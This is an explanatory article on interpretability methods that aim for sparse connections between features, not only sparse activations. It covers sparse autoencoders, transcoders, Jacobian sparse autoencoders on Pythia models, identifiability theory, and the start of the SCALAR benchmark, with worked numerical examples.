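# Methods that sparsify neural computation rather than activations

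## Why sparse features do not make a sparse computation

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained neural network computes its outputs, down to the individual weights where possible. Much of the field now works with sparse dictionaries, the best known of which is the sparse autoencoder. A sparse dictionary is a learned list of directions that lets a researcher describe a network's internal state, at one point in its computation, as a sum of a few readable parts. But the step from one state to the next can be complicated even when both states look simple. Several newer methods therefore look for sparse or readable structure in the step itself, or in the weights that carry it out.

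Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector of numbers for each token, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token separately. Neither overwrites the vector; each computes something from it and adds the result back. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified:

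x_mid = x_pre + attention(x_pre)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The residual stream vector at any depth is the token's initial embedding plus everything that earlier sublayers have added. Researchers say that a sublayer reads from the stream and writes to it. *StefanHex's Shortform*, a series of notes by the interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim, suggests thinking of the stream as a kind of shared memory.

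The MLP is where the difficulty lies. In its standard form it consists of two weight matrices around a nonlinearity:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

The first matrix turns the input into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron. The function σ then acts on each number separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The second matrix turns the list back into a vector of the original length. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP has 3,072 neurons. Trying to interpret these neurons one at a time mostly fails because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts.

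### Features, superposition and dictionaries

The usual explanation is that the network's concepts lie along directions in its activation space, and that these directions need not line up with the neurons. A direction that stands for one concept or property is a feature. If there are d features with strengths f_1 to f_d and directions w_1 to w_d, the activation vector is the sum

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_d w_d

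A space of m dimensions can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions. When the number of features, d, is larger than m, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that small ReLU networks can store more features than they have dimensions, and called this superposition. The paper made only cautious claims about how far this carried over to real networks.

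The smallest case of superposition fits two features into one dimension. Let h = f_1 − f_2, with both features non-negative and usually zero. When only f_1 is on, ReLU(h) equals f_1, and when only f_2 is on, ReLU(−h) equals f_2. Recovery fails only when both are on, which becomes rare as the features become sparse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses this case to show how strongly recovery depends on the decoder. The share of variance a ReLU decoder explains approaches 100% as the features become sparser, while no linear decoder explains more than 50%. The survey therefore defines superposition as overlapping feature directions from which a single decoder of a stated kind can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Polysemantic neurons are not enough to establish superposition, because rotating a set of perpendicular features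 away from the neuron axes also produces them.

In a trained network nobody knows the features in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover them from activations alone. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

s = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

Here x is the activation vector and s is a much longer list with one entry for each latent, or dictionary item. Row i of W_enc is the direction that latent i reads, and column i of W_dec is the direction it writes. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of s at zero. One way to keep s sparse is to penalise the total size of its entries. Another is the TopK rule, where φ keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Farnik and colleagues give typical sizes of about 1,000 numbers for the vector and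 about 32,000 latents for the dictionary. In their main experiments, 32 latents are active for each token.

A transcoder has nearly the same form and a different target. An SAE rebuilds the vector it reads, whereas a transcoder reads the MLP's input and tries to produce the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss measures how far the transcoder's output is from the real layer's, and the second penalises active latents, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. Training produces a wide, sparsely active replacement for the MLP. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, have 163,840 latents each. Transcoder latents do not seem to be harder to interpret than SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same layer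 of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, without knowing which latents came from which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's. This sample is large enough to rule out a large loss of interpretability, but too small to show much more.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work at Anthropic with a variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its latents read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so the reconstruction at layer ℓ adds up contributions from every layer so far:

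ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a_ℓ′

where a_ℓ′ lists the active latents at layer ℓ′. One latent can then do what would otherwise take a chain of similar latents in successive layers. When the largest CLT for an 18-layer test model took the place of all its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts.

### Two sparse states and a dense step between them

None of these training objectives contains a term for connections. A layer can have few active latents on each side and still have many connections between them, as a small example shows.

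Take a layer with four input and four output dimensions, and leave out the nonlinearity so that the layer is a single matrix. The input dictionary has four latents, one along each axis, and so does the output dictionary. Every input has exactly two latents on, each at strength 1. The matrix is:

| | input 1 | input 2 | input 3 | input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **output 1** | −½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **output 2** | ½ | −½ | ½ | ½ |
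| **output 3** | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| **output 4** | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |

When input latents 1 and 2 are on, output latents 1 and 2 stay off because the two contributions to each cancel (−½ + ½ = 0), while output latents 3 and 4 each receive ½ + ½ = 1. In general, turning on any two input latents turns on the two output latents with the other two numbers. Both dictionaries are sparse and reconstruct their vectors without error, but the table has no zeros, so every input latent affects every output latent.

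We can keep the layer and the data and change only the output dictionary, so that its four latents lie along the columns of the table instead of the axes. The output for the pair 1 and 2 was (0, 0, 1, 1), which is column 1 plus column 2, so this dictionary also describes it with two active latents and no error. But each output latent now depends only on the input latent with the same number, which leaves four of the sixteen connections. An SAE's training objective is the same for both dictionaries, because it measures only reconstruction and the number of active latents.

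The example has four latents in four dimensions, so there is no superposition, and the dense table comes entirely from the mismatch between the two dictionaries. StefanHex gives a similar explanation for real models. In a November 2024 note, he wrote that interactions between SAE features "by default, don't seem sparse", and listed this as the second big open problem of the field. In practice, one latent seems to affect a great many latents in the next layers. He thought this was to be expected if a layer can be decomposed in several ways and neighbouring layers end up with decompositions that do not correspond.

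Most of those effects are small. A typical latent has some strong connections and a long tail of weak ones, which ordinary SAE training does not push to zero. With 32 latents active on each side of an MLP, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible connections on a single token, and Farnik and colleagues point out that no mechanism makes any of them exactly zero. The tail can't simply be ignored, because many weak connections can add up to a large effect. If a latent has one incoming connection of strength 1 and a thousand of strength 0.01, all from latents with activation 1, the weak ones typically add up to about 0.3 when their signs are random and to 10 when their signs agree.

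The numbers of active latents and connections grow quickly over a whole model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses an open collection of SAEs for one of Google's Gemma 2 models, choosing one for each of 26 layers with close to 100 active latents per token. On a single example, between about 10,700 and 31,100 of the 425,984 latents receive a nonzero attribution score, which estimates a latent's influence on the output. That figure doesn't include the connections between latents. In the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, on the order of a hundred latents are active per token, but the graph of effects between them can reach millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained, but it often still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

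### Why the connections matter

Farnik and colleagues compare a Python function that takes five arguments and returns one value with one that takes 32,000. They argue that the second would be nearly impossible to reason about however clearly its arguments were named, so readable variables are not enough. In a post about the same work, also titled *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik asks for two properties in a network's computational graph: each node should stand for one readable thing, and relatively few edges should connect the nodes. SAEs are meant to provide the first. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for connections between SAEs, starts from the same premise.

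The comparison is persuasive but slightly too strong. An average of 32,000 numbers is a function of 32,000 arguments, yet it is easy to understand. A function is hard to understand when it has many arguments that all matter and follow no pattern, and Farnik's post adds the condition that nobody can rewrite the function in a simpler form. Connection sparsity, the property that each latent depends on and affects only a few others, is thus one kind of simplicity among several. Its advantage is that researchers can measure it and train for it. Farnik and colleagues do so with a penalty on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that records how much each output latent changes when an input latent changes slightly.

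A reader of the post raised a more basic objection, that this seems to sparsify the computation of the autoencoders when the goal was to understand the language model. The four-dimensional example partly supports the objection. The connections went from dense to sparse because the output dictionary changed, while the matrix stayed the same. Connection sparsity is therefore a property of a layer together with a pair of dictionaries. The second dictionary did reveal something true and simple about the matrix, but a sparse table of connections does not show how the weights produce it.

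### From connections to weights

One may want a description with few connections between features, and also an account of the weights that make those connections. It is possible to have the first without the second.

Dunefsky and colleagues explain why it is hard to get an account of a layer's computation that holds across inputs from SAEs. An SAE latent is usually a dense combination of many neurons, so tracing how a latent before the MLP affects one after it may require tracking an unmanageable number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The common workaround is to intervene on one input and see what changes, but the result is then established only for that input. If such a test shows that a latent for Polish surnames switches on a certain latent after the MLP, it doesn't show whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later latent stays off in some texts where the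 Polish one is on. Transcoders address this with virtual weights, which are fixed connection strengths computed from the write direction of one latent and the read direction of another. But these weights belong to the transcoder, which has a different form from the layer it replaces. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that this makes it hard to know which of the model's actual parameters to edit for a given change in behaviour, or how the model will behave on data unlike the data under study.

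An account of the original weights needs a way to divide them into parts, and the usual part is a rank-one matrix. Given two vectors u and v, the matrix u vᵀ acts on an input x as follows:

(u vᵀ) x = u (v · x)

The rank-one matrix uvᵀ multiplies u by v · x, which measures how much of the input x lies along v. It therefore reads direction v and writes direction u. With v = (1, 1) and u = (0, 3), the input (2, −1) gives v · x = 1 and the output (0, 3), while the input (1, −1) gives v · x = 0 and the output (0, 0).

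Every matrix can be written as a sum of such weight components in infinitely many ways. The standard choice, the singular value decomposition, uses perpendicular directions and never needs more components than the matrix has rows or columns. That is too few if the layer works on features in superposition. Parameter decomposition methods instead learn the components, aiming for a set in which only a few matter on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more components than rows or columns to accommodate superposition.

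A weight component resembles a transcoder latent, since both read from one direction and write to another. But a transcoder latent runs from the MLP's input to its output, replacing both matrices and the nonlinearity, while a weight component sits inside a single matrix. In W_in, for example, it writes a pattern over neurons, which the nonlinearity and W_out must still process. The component is part of the network itself, but its vector v is just 768 numbers until someone works out which property of the text it detects.

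If a component of W_in reads a direction close to the one an SAE has found for Polish surnames, one could label the component's input with that feature, and label the outputs of W_out components in the same way. But the components' directions need not match the SAE's. A component may read a blend of many features, and when features overlap, splitting a matrix into one component per feature can give components that don't add up to the original matrix. In a two-dimensional example from StefanHex, a matrix that multiplies everything by 5 is split into one component for each of three features, and the components add up to a matrix that multiplies everything by 7.5. It is unclear whether features can label what the weight components read and write, or whether superposition returns as a mismatch between features and components.

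## Jacobian sparse autoencoders

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) preceded Farnik and colleagues in looking for a description of activations in which neighbouring layers interact sparsely. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, they chose new axes for each layer, assuming that a layer has no more features than dimensions and that a change of axes would therefore be enough. They computed the Jacobian from each layer to the next on every data point, stacked these Jacobians into one tall matrix, and took its singular vectors as the new axes. In a small image classifier, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to preserve performance. In GPT-2 small, they could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions while raising the model's loss by 0.1, but plain principal components did almost as well, and the remaining graph was hard to interpret.

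For a single input, this approach always works, because the singular value decomposition turns any one Jacobian into a diagonal matrix. Finding one set of directions that works for all inputs is harder. Farnik and colleagues address this problem with Jacobian sparse autoencoders (JSAEs), which are pairs of dictionaries much larger than the activation space. JSAEs learn the directions by training instead of computing them from a decomposition.

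### The map and the loss

A JSAE pair consists of one SAE on the MLP's input x and another on its output y = f(x). The MLP itself stays frozen. To express the MLP in terms of latents, Farnik and colleagues chain four functions together:

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k

The chain runs from right to left. It starts from the list of input latents s_x, and τ_k keeps the k largest entries. The first SAE's decoder d_x turns the list into an ordinary activation vector x̂, the MLP f processes that vector, and the second SAE's encoder e_y turns the result into a list of output latents s_y, again with at most k entries on. The Jacobian of this map has one entry for each pair of latents:

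J_ij = ∂s_y,i / ∂s_x,j

An entry of 0.3 means that raising input latent j by a small amount raises output latent i by 0.3 times that amount. The loss adds the sizes of all these entries to the reconstruction errors of the two SAEs:

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σ_i Σ_j |J_ij|

The loss needs no separate term for sparse latents because TopK fixes how many are active. With λ = 0, it reduces to the loss for two ordinary SAEs trained at the same time. The sum of absolute values is an L1 penalty, the usual substitute for counting nonzero entries, since a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow. According to Farnik's forum post about the work, the researchers tried about a dozen penalties and kept L1 for simplicity, although one called SCAD did slightly better.

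Farnik and colleagues train the second SAE on the MLP's output for its actual input x, so both dictionaries describe activations that occur in the model. An early version used the MLP's output for the first SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead, but then the second SAE's training data changed whenever the first SAE did, and were meaningless at the start of training.

### From a trillion entries to a thousand per token

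Computing this penalty directly is infeasible. With about 32,000 latents on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the Jacobian has 1,000 × 32,000 × 32,000 entries, or about a trillion. At four bytes each, they would take up about four terabytes of memory at every training step.

TopK makes nearly all of the Jacobian's entries zero. On any token only k output latents are active, and a small change to the input leaves the others at zero, so their rows are zero. The extra τ_k at the start of the chain makes the columns for inactive input latents zero too. Because s_x already has only k nonzero entries, τ_k leaves its value unchanged but changes the derivative. An inactive latent nudged slightly above zero still falls outside the top k and has no effect, whereas without τ_k it would change x̂ and produce a nonzero column. This leaves a k × k table for each token, about a million times smaller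 than the full Jacobian.

Automatic differentiation would still need k backward passes to fill that table. For an MLP of the GPT-2 kind, with z = W_in x̂ + b_in and y = W_out σ(z) + b_out, the chain rule gives the answer directly. Suppose input latent j rises by a small amount δ:

1. The vector x̂ moves by δ times column j of the first SAE's decoder, W_dec,x.
2. The inputs to the neurons move by W_in times that shift.
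3. Each neuron ℓ multiplies its own shift by its current slope, σ′(z_ℓ).
4. W_out turns the neurons' changes into a change in y.
5. Row i of the second SAE's encoder, W_enc,y, picks out how far y has moved along the direction that output latent i reads.

If we keep only the columns and rows of active latents, the whole table is

J_active = (W_enc,y W_out) · diag(σ′(z)) · (W_in W_dec,x)

where diag(σ′(z)) is a matrix with the neurons' slopes on its diagonal. This takes three matrix multiplications and some scaling. Farnik and colleagues trained ten JSAE pairs and ten ordinary SAEs on Pythia-70m, for 100 million tokens each on one consumer graphics card. A pair took 72 minutes on average and a single SAE took 33. Two separate SAEs would have taken 66, so the Jacobian term itself adds only about a tenth.

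After training, the two outer brackets are the same for every token, and only the slopes in the middle change. One outer bracket gives how strongly each input latent drives each neuron, and the other gives how strongly each neuron drives each output latent.

### A two-by-two example

Take two input latents and two output latents, all active, in a layer with two dimensions and three ReLU neurons. Let the decoder and encoder be the identity, so that each latent is simply one coordinate, and leave out the biases. The weights are

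W_in = [1, 1; 1, −1; −1, 1]

W_out = [½, ½, 0; ½, −½, 1]

with semicolons between rows. On a token with s_x = (2, 1), the inputs to the neurons are z = (3, 1, −1). The first two neurons are on, with slope 1, and the third is off, with slope 0. The output is (2, 1), and the entries of the Jacobian are:

J_11 = ½·1 + ½·1 = 1

J_12 = ½·1 + ½·(−1) = 0

J_21 = ½·1 − ½·1 = 0

J_22 = ½·1 − ½·(−1) = 1

Each output latent depends on one input latent, and the penalty is λ(1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = λ/2. If the output encoder instead had the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), a suitable decoder could still reconstruct y exactly, but the Jacobian would be [1, 1; 0, 1] and the penalty would be 3λ/4. Training can lower the penalty only by changing the dictionaries.

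With the first encoder and another token, s_x = (1, 2), the neuron inputs become (3, −1, 1), so the second neuron switches off and the third switches on. The Jacobian is now [½, ½; −½, 3/2]. The weights and latents are the same as before, and all four connections are present.

The example also shows how a derivative can be misleading. At the first token, J_12 = 0 suggests that input latent 2 has no effect on output latent 1. This is correct as input latent 2 rises from 1 to 2, but when it rises further to 3, the neurons switch over and output latent 1 increases from 2 to 2.5.

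### Results on the Pythia models

Farnik and colleagues trained JSAEs on the open language models Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, using 300 million tokens of general text and k = 32. In the main experiments on Pythia-410m, each dictionary had 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream, or about 65,000. They then counted the Jacobian entries above various thresholds over 10 million tokens and found far fewer large ones than with ordinary SAEs.

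When λ is small, the pair behaves like two ordinary SAEs. As λ grows, the Jacobian's entries shrink and the reconstructions get worse. The best balance was near λ = 0.5 on Pythia-410m and near 1 on Pythia-70m. At those values, the Jacobian was much sparser than with ordinary SAEs, and the language model's predictions were only slightly worse. On Pythia-160m, every quality measure declined when λ was above 1. At a fixed λ, reconstructions were worse in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. The authors suspect that tuning each layer separately would improve them.

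Nearly all the loss of quality occurred in the output SAE. Farnik and colleagues leave the reason open, but the Jacobian's closed form suggests a possible one. The penalty depends on the input SAE's decoder, whose columns they rescale to length 1 after every step, and on the output SAE's encoder, whose rows can have any length. The output SAE may therefore be able to lower the penalty by producing weaker activations, which would worsen its reconstruction.

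The paper measured interpretability with an automatic test. A language model reads the texts that most activate a latent and writes an explanation. A model, prompted separately, then judges from the explanation alone whether the highlighted tokens in a passage activate the latent. JSAE latents scored about as well as ordinary ones. This is reassuring but weak evidence. Earlier work involving three of the paper's four authors found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised transformer score about as well on such tests as SAEs trained on a real one, so a good score doesn't show that the latents capture what a model has learned.

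Jacobian sparsity distinguished trained language models from random ones more clearly. Farnik and colleagues re-initialised the models' weights at random and trained both kinds of SAE on them. With both kinds, the Jacobians were sparser in the trained models than in the random ones. JSAEs also increased sparsity over ordinary SAEs by much more in the trained models. If the penalty could force sparse connections on any MLP, the random models should have benefited just as much. Farnik and colleagues conclude that training gives language models sparse computational structure, and that ordinary SAEs align with it only a little better than chance.

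In an outside test on a toy language model, *SCALAR* measured a smaller benefit, an overall improvement of 8.54% over ordinary TopK SAEs, with losses in some layers. All the results concern one MLP at a time, and only a type that most recent language models have replaced with gated MLPs, where one set of neurons multiplies another. Farnik and colleagues expect JSAEs to extend easily to gated MLPs. A commenter on the forum post was less sure, because transcoders seem to do worse on gated models and JSAEs might too.

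### Local derivatives and larger changes

A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but researchers usually want to know what happens when a latent switches off altogether. To test whether the Jacobian is still informative for changes that large, Farnik and colleagues took pairs of active input and output latents. They measured the output latent while varying the input latent from zero to somewhat beyond its normal value, with all other input latents held fixed. Of the 10,000 resulting curves, 88% were straight lines. Another 10% were flat up to some point, then jumped and rose in a straight line. The remaining 2% had other shapes, and most of those were nearly straight.

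In a second test they subtracted 1 from an input latent, a large change given the median activation of 2.5. For 97.7% of 10 million latent pairs, the size of the Jacobian entry almost exactly matched the size of the change in the output latent. In most of the exceptions, the entry was near zero and the change was large. Most of these pairs had curves with a jump, and the original activation was so close to the jump that subtracting 1 switched the output latent off.

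This is a good answer for one latent at a time, but it does not fully support the paper's summary that f_s is "mostly linear". For example, the function s_1 · s_2 is a straight line in s_1 when s_2 is fixed, and vice versa, so every curve of the kind that Farnik and colleagues tested would count as linear. Yet its derivative with respect to s_1 is s_2, which changes from token to token and is zero when the second latent is inactive. A function that is linear in all its inputs jointly would have the same Jacobian everywhere, and the tests do not establish that for the MLP.

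The penalty and the linearity test also leave out latents that are off. If an input latent keeps an output latent from firing, the output latent is not among the top k, so its row of the Jacobian is zero by construction. Neither method detects this suppression, although it is part of the layer's computation. "Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders: Sparsify Computations, Not Just Activations" says that a sparse computational graph implies a sparse Jacobian, but not the reverse.

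### Connections that vary from token to token

The loss penalises each token's Jacobian separately, so the strong connections can differ from one token to the next. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, a forum post about an attempt to sparsify a whole network with fixed, masked virtual weights, therefore describes JSAE connections as sparse only in a "weak sense". On each token, a few input latents account for most of the effect on an output latent, but others still make small contributions.

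The objection has some merit because sparse connections are easy to get on a single token, as the singular value decomposition shows. JSAEs use the same two dictionaries on every token, so they can't use a separate decomposition for each one. But different latents in a dictionary of 65,000 can be active on different tokens, which gives JSAEs more freedom than a fixed set of axes would.

Farnik and colleagues collected some statistics for another purpose that help gauge the problem. For each pair of latents that were ever active together, they recorded the average size of the Jacobian entry and its standard deviation. On Pythia-70m, the medians across pairs were 0.0087 for the average and 0.0018 for the standard deviation. On Pythia-410m, they were 0.00068 and 0.00020. Entries thus seem to vary by roughly 20 to 30% between tokens, far less than the reshuffling in the two-by-two example. The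 estimate is rough because the median pair was active together only three times in the first sample and six in the second, and it covers only tokens where both latents are active. Within those limits, the connection between two given latents looks fairly stable, and most of the variation between tokens would come from which latents are active.

Farnik and colleagues count the Jacobian entries above a threshold, often 0.01, and treat the rest as absent, but many weak connections can add up to a large effect. Testing whether they do would require deleting the small connections and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen.

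### Fewer connections or only smaller ones

The threshold is also a problem because shrinking a Jacobian's entries lowers the L1 penalty, just as having fewer nonzero entries does. For example, if the entries are 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, all four exceed the threshold of 0.01. Dividing them by five puts all four below it, although the pattern of connections has not changed. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025), which deals with recovering hidden sources from mixtures, uses the same kind of penalty on a Jacobian to limit its size, not to make it sparse.

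The easiest way to exploit the penalty would be to halve every output latent and double the decoder weights, which would halve the Jacobian without changing the reconstruction. Rescaling the decoder columns to length 1 prevents this, but it does not prevent shrinking the output latents overall in a way that makes the reconstruction slightly worse.

Farnik and colleagues compare norms to show that the Jacobian becomes sparser rather than just smaller. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. Higher norms, such as L4, depend more on the largest entries, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value alone. If a Jacobian with entries 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 shrinks by half, its L1 norm falls from 1.9 to 0.95 and its L∞ norm from 1 to 0.5. If only the three small entries vanish, the L1 norm falls to 1 while the L∞ norm stays at 1. On one layer of Pythia-70m, averaged over a million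 tokens, the lower norms fell as λ rose and the higher ones stayed nearly constant. In that layer, then, the JSAE Jacobian was slightly smaller than that of ordinary SAEs, but most of the difference was a real increase in sparsity.

It does not settle the comparison between trained and random models, which a commenter on the forum post challenged on the same grounds. Suppose training only multiplied an MLP's output by a small constant. Every Jacobian entry would shrink by that factor, fewer would pass the threshold, and the trained model would seem sparser although it computed the same function on a smaller scale. The commenter proposed measures that ignore scale, such as the ratio of the L1 and L2 norms, but pointed out that even these are not enough, because stretching all activations along one feature's direction would enlarge some Jacobian entries and leave others unchanged. This would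 change the measured sparsity even though the computation is essentially the same.

Farnik agreed with much of this, suggested that dividing by the L4 or L∞ norm would be better than dividing by L2, and said the random-weights result was not really a central claim of the paper. That concession is awkward because the control is the paper's main evidence that the sparse connections are part of what the model has learned. The larger relative gain for trained models is harder to explain by scale than the simple difference between trained and random models, because each gain compares two kinds of SAE on the same network. But a fixed threshold can also distort relative gains when the two networks' entries lie at different distances from it. The control is only suggestive evidence until someone repeats it with a measure that corrects for scale.

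### Strong connections between similar latents

For sparse connections to explain an MLP, a person should be able to look at a strong connection and see what it does. Farnik and colleagues found this harder than they had expected. They had assumed that the Jacobian entry for a pair of latents would tend to be large when both were strongly active, but on a sample of 10,000 tokens in Pythia-70m, most of the correlations between entry size and activation strength were only about 0.1.

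They then ranked the pairs of input and output latents by the average size of their Jacobian entry and looked at text examples for the top 32. They give five pairs from Pythia-410m to show the range. In four of them, both latents respond to the same thing: "non-", fragments of German names, food service, or the token before the "'t" in words such as "didn't". In the fifth, the input latent responds weakly to "there" and strongly to a verb such as "may" or "would" after it, while the output latent responds to both.

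So in four of the five cases, the strong connection links an input latent to a near-copy of itself among the output latents. These connections are easy to interpret and may accurately describe a layer that strengthens what is already in the residual stream, but they explain little about how the MLP combines several properties into a new one. Another commenter on the post noted that matching each output latent with the most similar input latent is a good baseline. It remains an open question whether JSAEs find much that this matching would miss.

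These examples also show that a large derivative does not mean a large contribution. In a sentence ending in "isn", the input latent for negative contractions reaches 16.8 and its Jacobian entry is 0.39. If the relation is linear, the input contributes about 6.6, enough to account for all of the output latent's activation of 5.7. In the top example for "there", the entry is 0.33, but the input latent never exceeds 0.57, so it contributes at most 0.19 to an output latent that reaches 4.7. Ranking connections by derivative would put these two close together, but multiplying each derivative by the input's activation would separate them.

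Farnik and colleagues say that interpreting pairs is subtle and leave it to later work. One reader wrote that the paper would be much more compelling with a clear gain on an interpretability measure or a good worked example. Farnik agreed and cited a lack of engineering time.

### Whether the model or the autoencoders become simpler

The reader who objected that JSAEs sparsify the autoencoders also asked why not prune the language model's weights instead. JSAE training does change only the outer factors of the closed form, which belong to the SAEs.

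Whether the connections can be sparse also depends on the model, because the two SAEs must reconstruct its real activations from 32 latents, using the same dictionaries for every token. Some MLPs may allow a pair of dictionaries that does this with few strong connections, while others may not. This is why the random-weights control and the doubts about scale are important. Farnik's post describes the work as a test of the hypothesis that a sparse description exists at all. If none did, Farnik argues, a human could not understand the network even with the help of a much better AI researcher.

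Pruning addresses a different question because it changes the network. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short forum post, distinguishes three properties that are easily confused: features that are rarely on, features with few connections, and matrices made mostly of zeros. It counts JSAEs as an attempt at sparse connections. Zeros in the weights also give sparse connections if neurons and residual stream channels are treated as the features. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train transformers this way, but the training takes a very large amount of compute, whereas JSAEs can be applied to an existing model.

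JSAEs do not explain how the MLP's weights produce the sparse Jacobian. In the two-by-two example, J_12 was zero because two neurons connected input latent 2 to output latent 1, and their contributions of +½ and −½ cancelled. In Pythia-410m, each Jacobian entry is a sum over about four thousand neurons, so a value near zero can mean either that the neurons contribute almost nothing or that they make large contributions that cancel. In the first case, separate connections could be traced to separate parts of W_in and W_out. In the second, the connections are simple only after all the neurons are summed. JSAE features can therefore label the MLP's inputs and outputs without showing how to divide its weight matrices among the connections.

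### Dependency sparsity in theory

Farnik also asks in the post how one could tell whether a sparse graph is the true one. A body of theory addresses the similar question of when sparse dependencies determine the hidden variables behind a set of data. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove results of this kind in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* and cite JSAEs as one use of dependency sparsity, but their theorems concern the Jacobian of a different map.

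The theorem assumes that an unknown function g produces observed variables X from latent variables Z, so that X = g(Z). The Jacobian here is that of g, from latents to observations, and an entry counts as present if it is nonzero for at least one value of Z. Suppose one observed variable depends on latents 1 and 2, another depends on latents 2 and 3, and a second model fits the same data with no more nonzero Jacobian entries than the true one. Under the theorem's conditions, the second model cannot mix the shared latent 2 with latent 1 or 3, and it cannot mix 1 with 3. If the dependencies vary enough to single out every latent in this way, the data determine all the latents up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each.

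The condition applies only to the fitted model, so the true dependencies do not have to be sparse. *DSReg* (2026), which also works with the Jacobian from latents to observations, has a similar guarantee, which requires only that no two latents affect exactly the same set of observed variables. *DSReg* adds that a dense code can have very sparse dependencies. This is the converse of the problem with ordinary SAEs, which have sparse codes but dense connections.

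Zheng and colleagues compared an L1 penalty on the Jacobian with an L1 penalty on the latents, using images with known properties such as colour and shape. They scored how neatly each latent matched one property. For one type of model and one dataset, the Jacobian penalty raised the score from 0.484 to 0.575, while the penalty on latents gave 0.477. Most of the other comparisons also favoured the Jacobian penalty, but by smaller margins.

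These results make it plausible that sparse dependencies help identify real variables, but the theorems do not carry over to JSAEs. The Jacobian in a JSAE runs from one learned dictionary to another through the MLP, so neither end is a fixed set of observations. The theorems also require g to be smooth and injective (different latents always give different observations), but f_s passes some 65,000 possible latents through a vector of about 1,000 numbers, and TopK makes it discontinuous.

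An SAE's decoder is closer to g, because it maps latents to observable activations. But its Jacobian is the matrix W_dec at every input, and Zheng and colleagues require the derivatives to vary. An observed variable that depends on five latents must have five linearly independent sets of derivatives at different inputs, and a linear map has only one. A theory for JSAEs would have to cover two dictionaries learned together, each with more latents than dimensions, and none of these results does.

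## An independent benchmark of connection sparsity

Farnik and colleagues counted the small entries of the Jacobian but did not delete the corresponding connections. *SCALAR*, a benchmark published in November 2025 by Sean Fillingham and colleagues, deletes connections and measures how much the model's predictions change. No one on the SCALAR team co-wrote the JSAE paper, but the team compares JSAEs with a design of its own. One member, Stefan Heimersheim, had named dense interactions between SAE features as an open problem a year earlier.

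Most of the tests use a very small transformer that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. It has 216,000 parameters, four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. An ordinary dictionary for this model has 512 latents, so there are 512 × 512 = 262,144 possible connections, or edges, between two dictionaries.

### How the benchmark cuts connections

The benchmark computes a score for a pair of SAEs in four steps:

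1. Rank all edges by how strongly the upstream latent affects the downstream one.
2. Keep the n strongest edges and cut the rest.
3. Run the model with the cut circuit in place, and measure how far its predictions are from those of the original model.
4. Repeat for many values of n, plot the error against n, and take the area under the curve.

The ranking uses integrated gradients, a method that averages a derivative along a path instead of taking it at one point. If s is the list of upstream latents and f_j(s) is the resulting value of downstream latent j, the contribution of upstream latent i is

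a_ji = s_i ∫₀¹ (∂f_j/∂s_i)(zs) dz

The path runs from all latents at zero (z = 0) to their actual values (z = 1). Suppose there is one upstream latent, s = 3, and the downstream latent is f(s) = ReLU(s − 1) = 2. The derivative at s = 3 is 1, and multiplying it by the activation gives 3, which is too high. Along the path, the slope is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so the integrated gradient is 3 × ⅔ = 2. Fillingham and colleagues approximate the integral with five points, repeat the calculation on 576 samples of activations, and rank each edge by the root mean square of its contributions.

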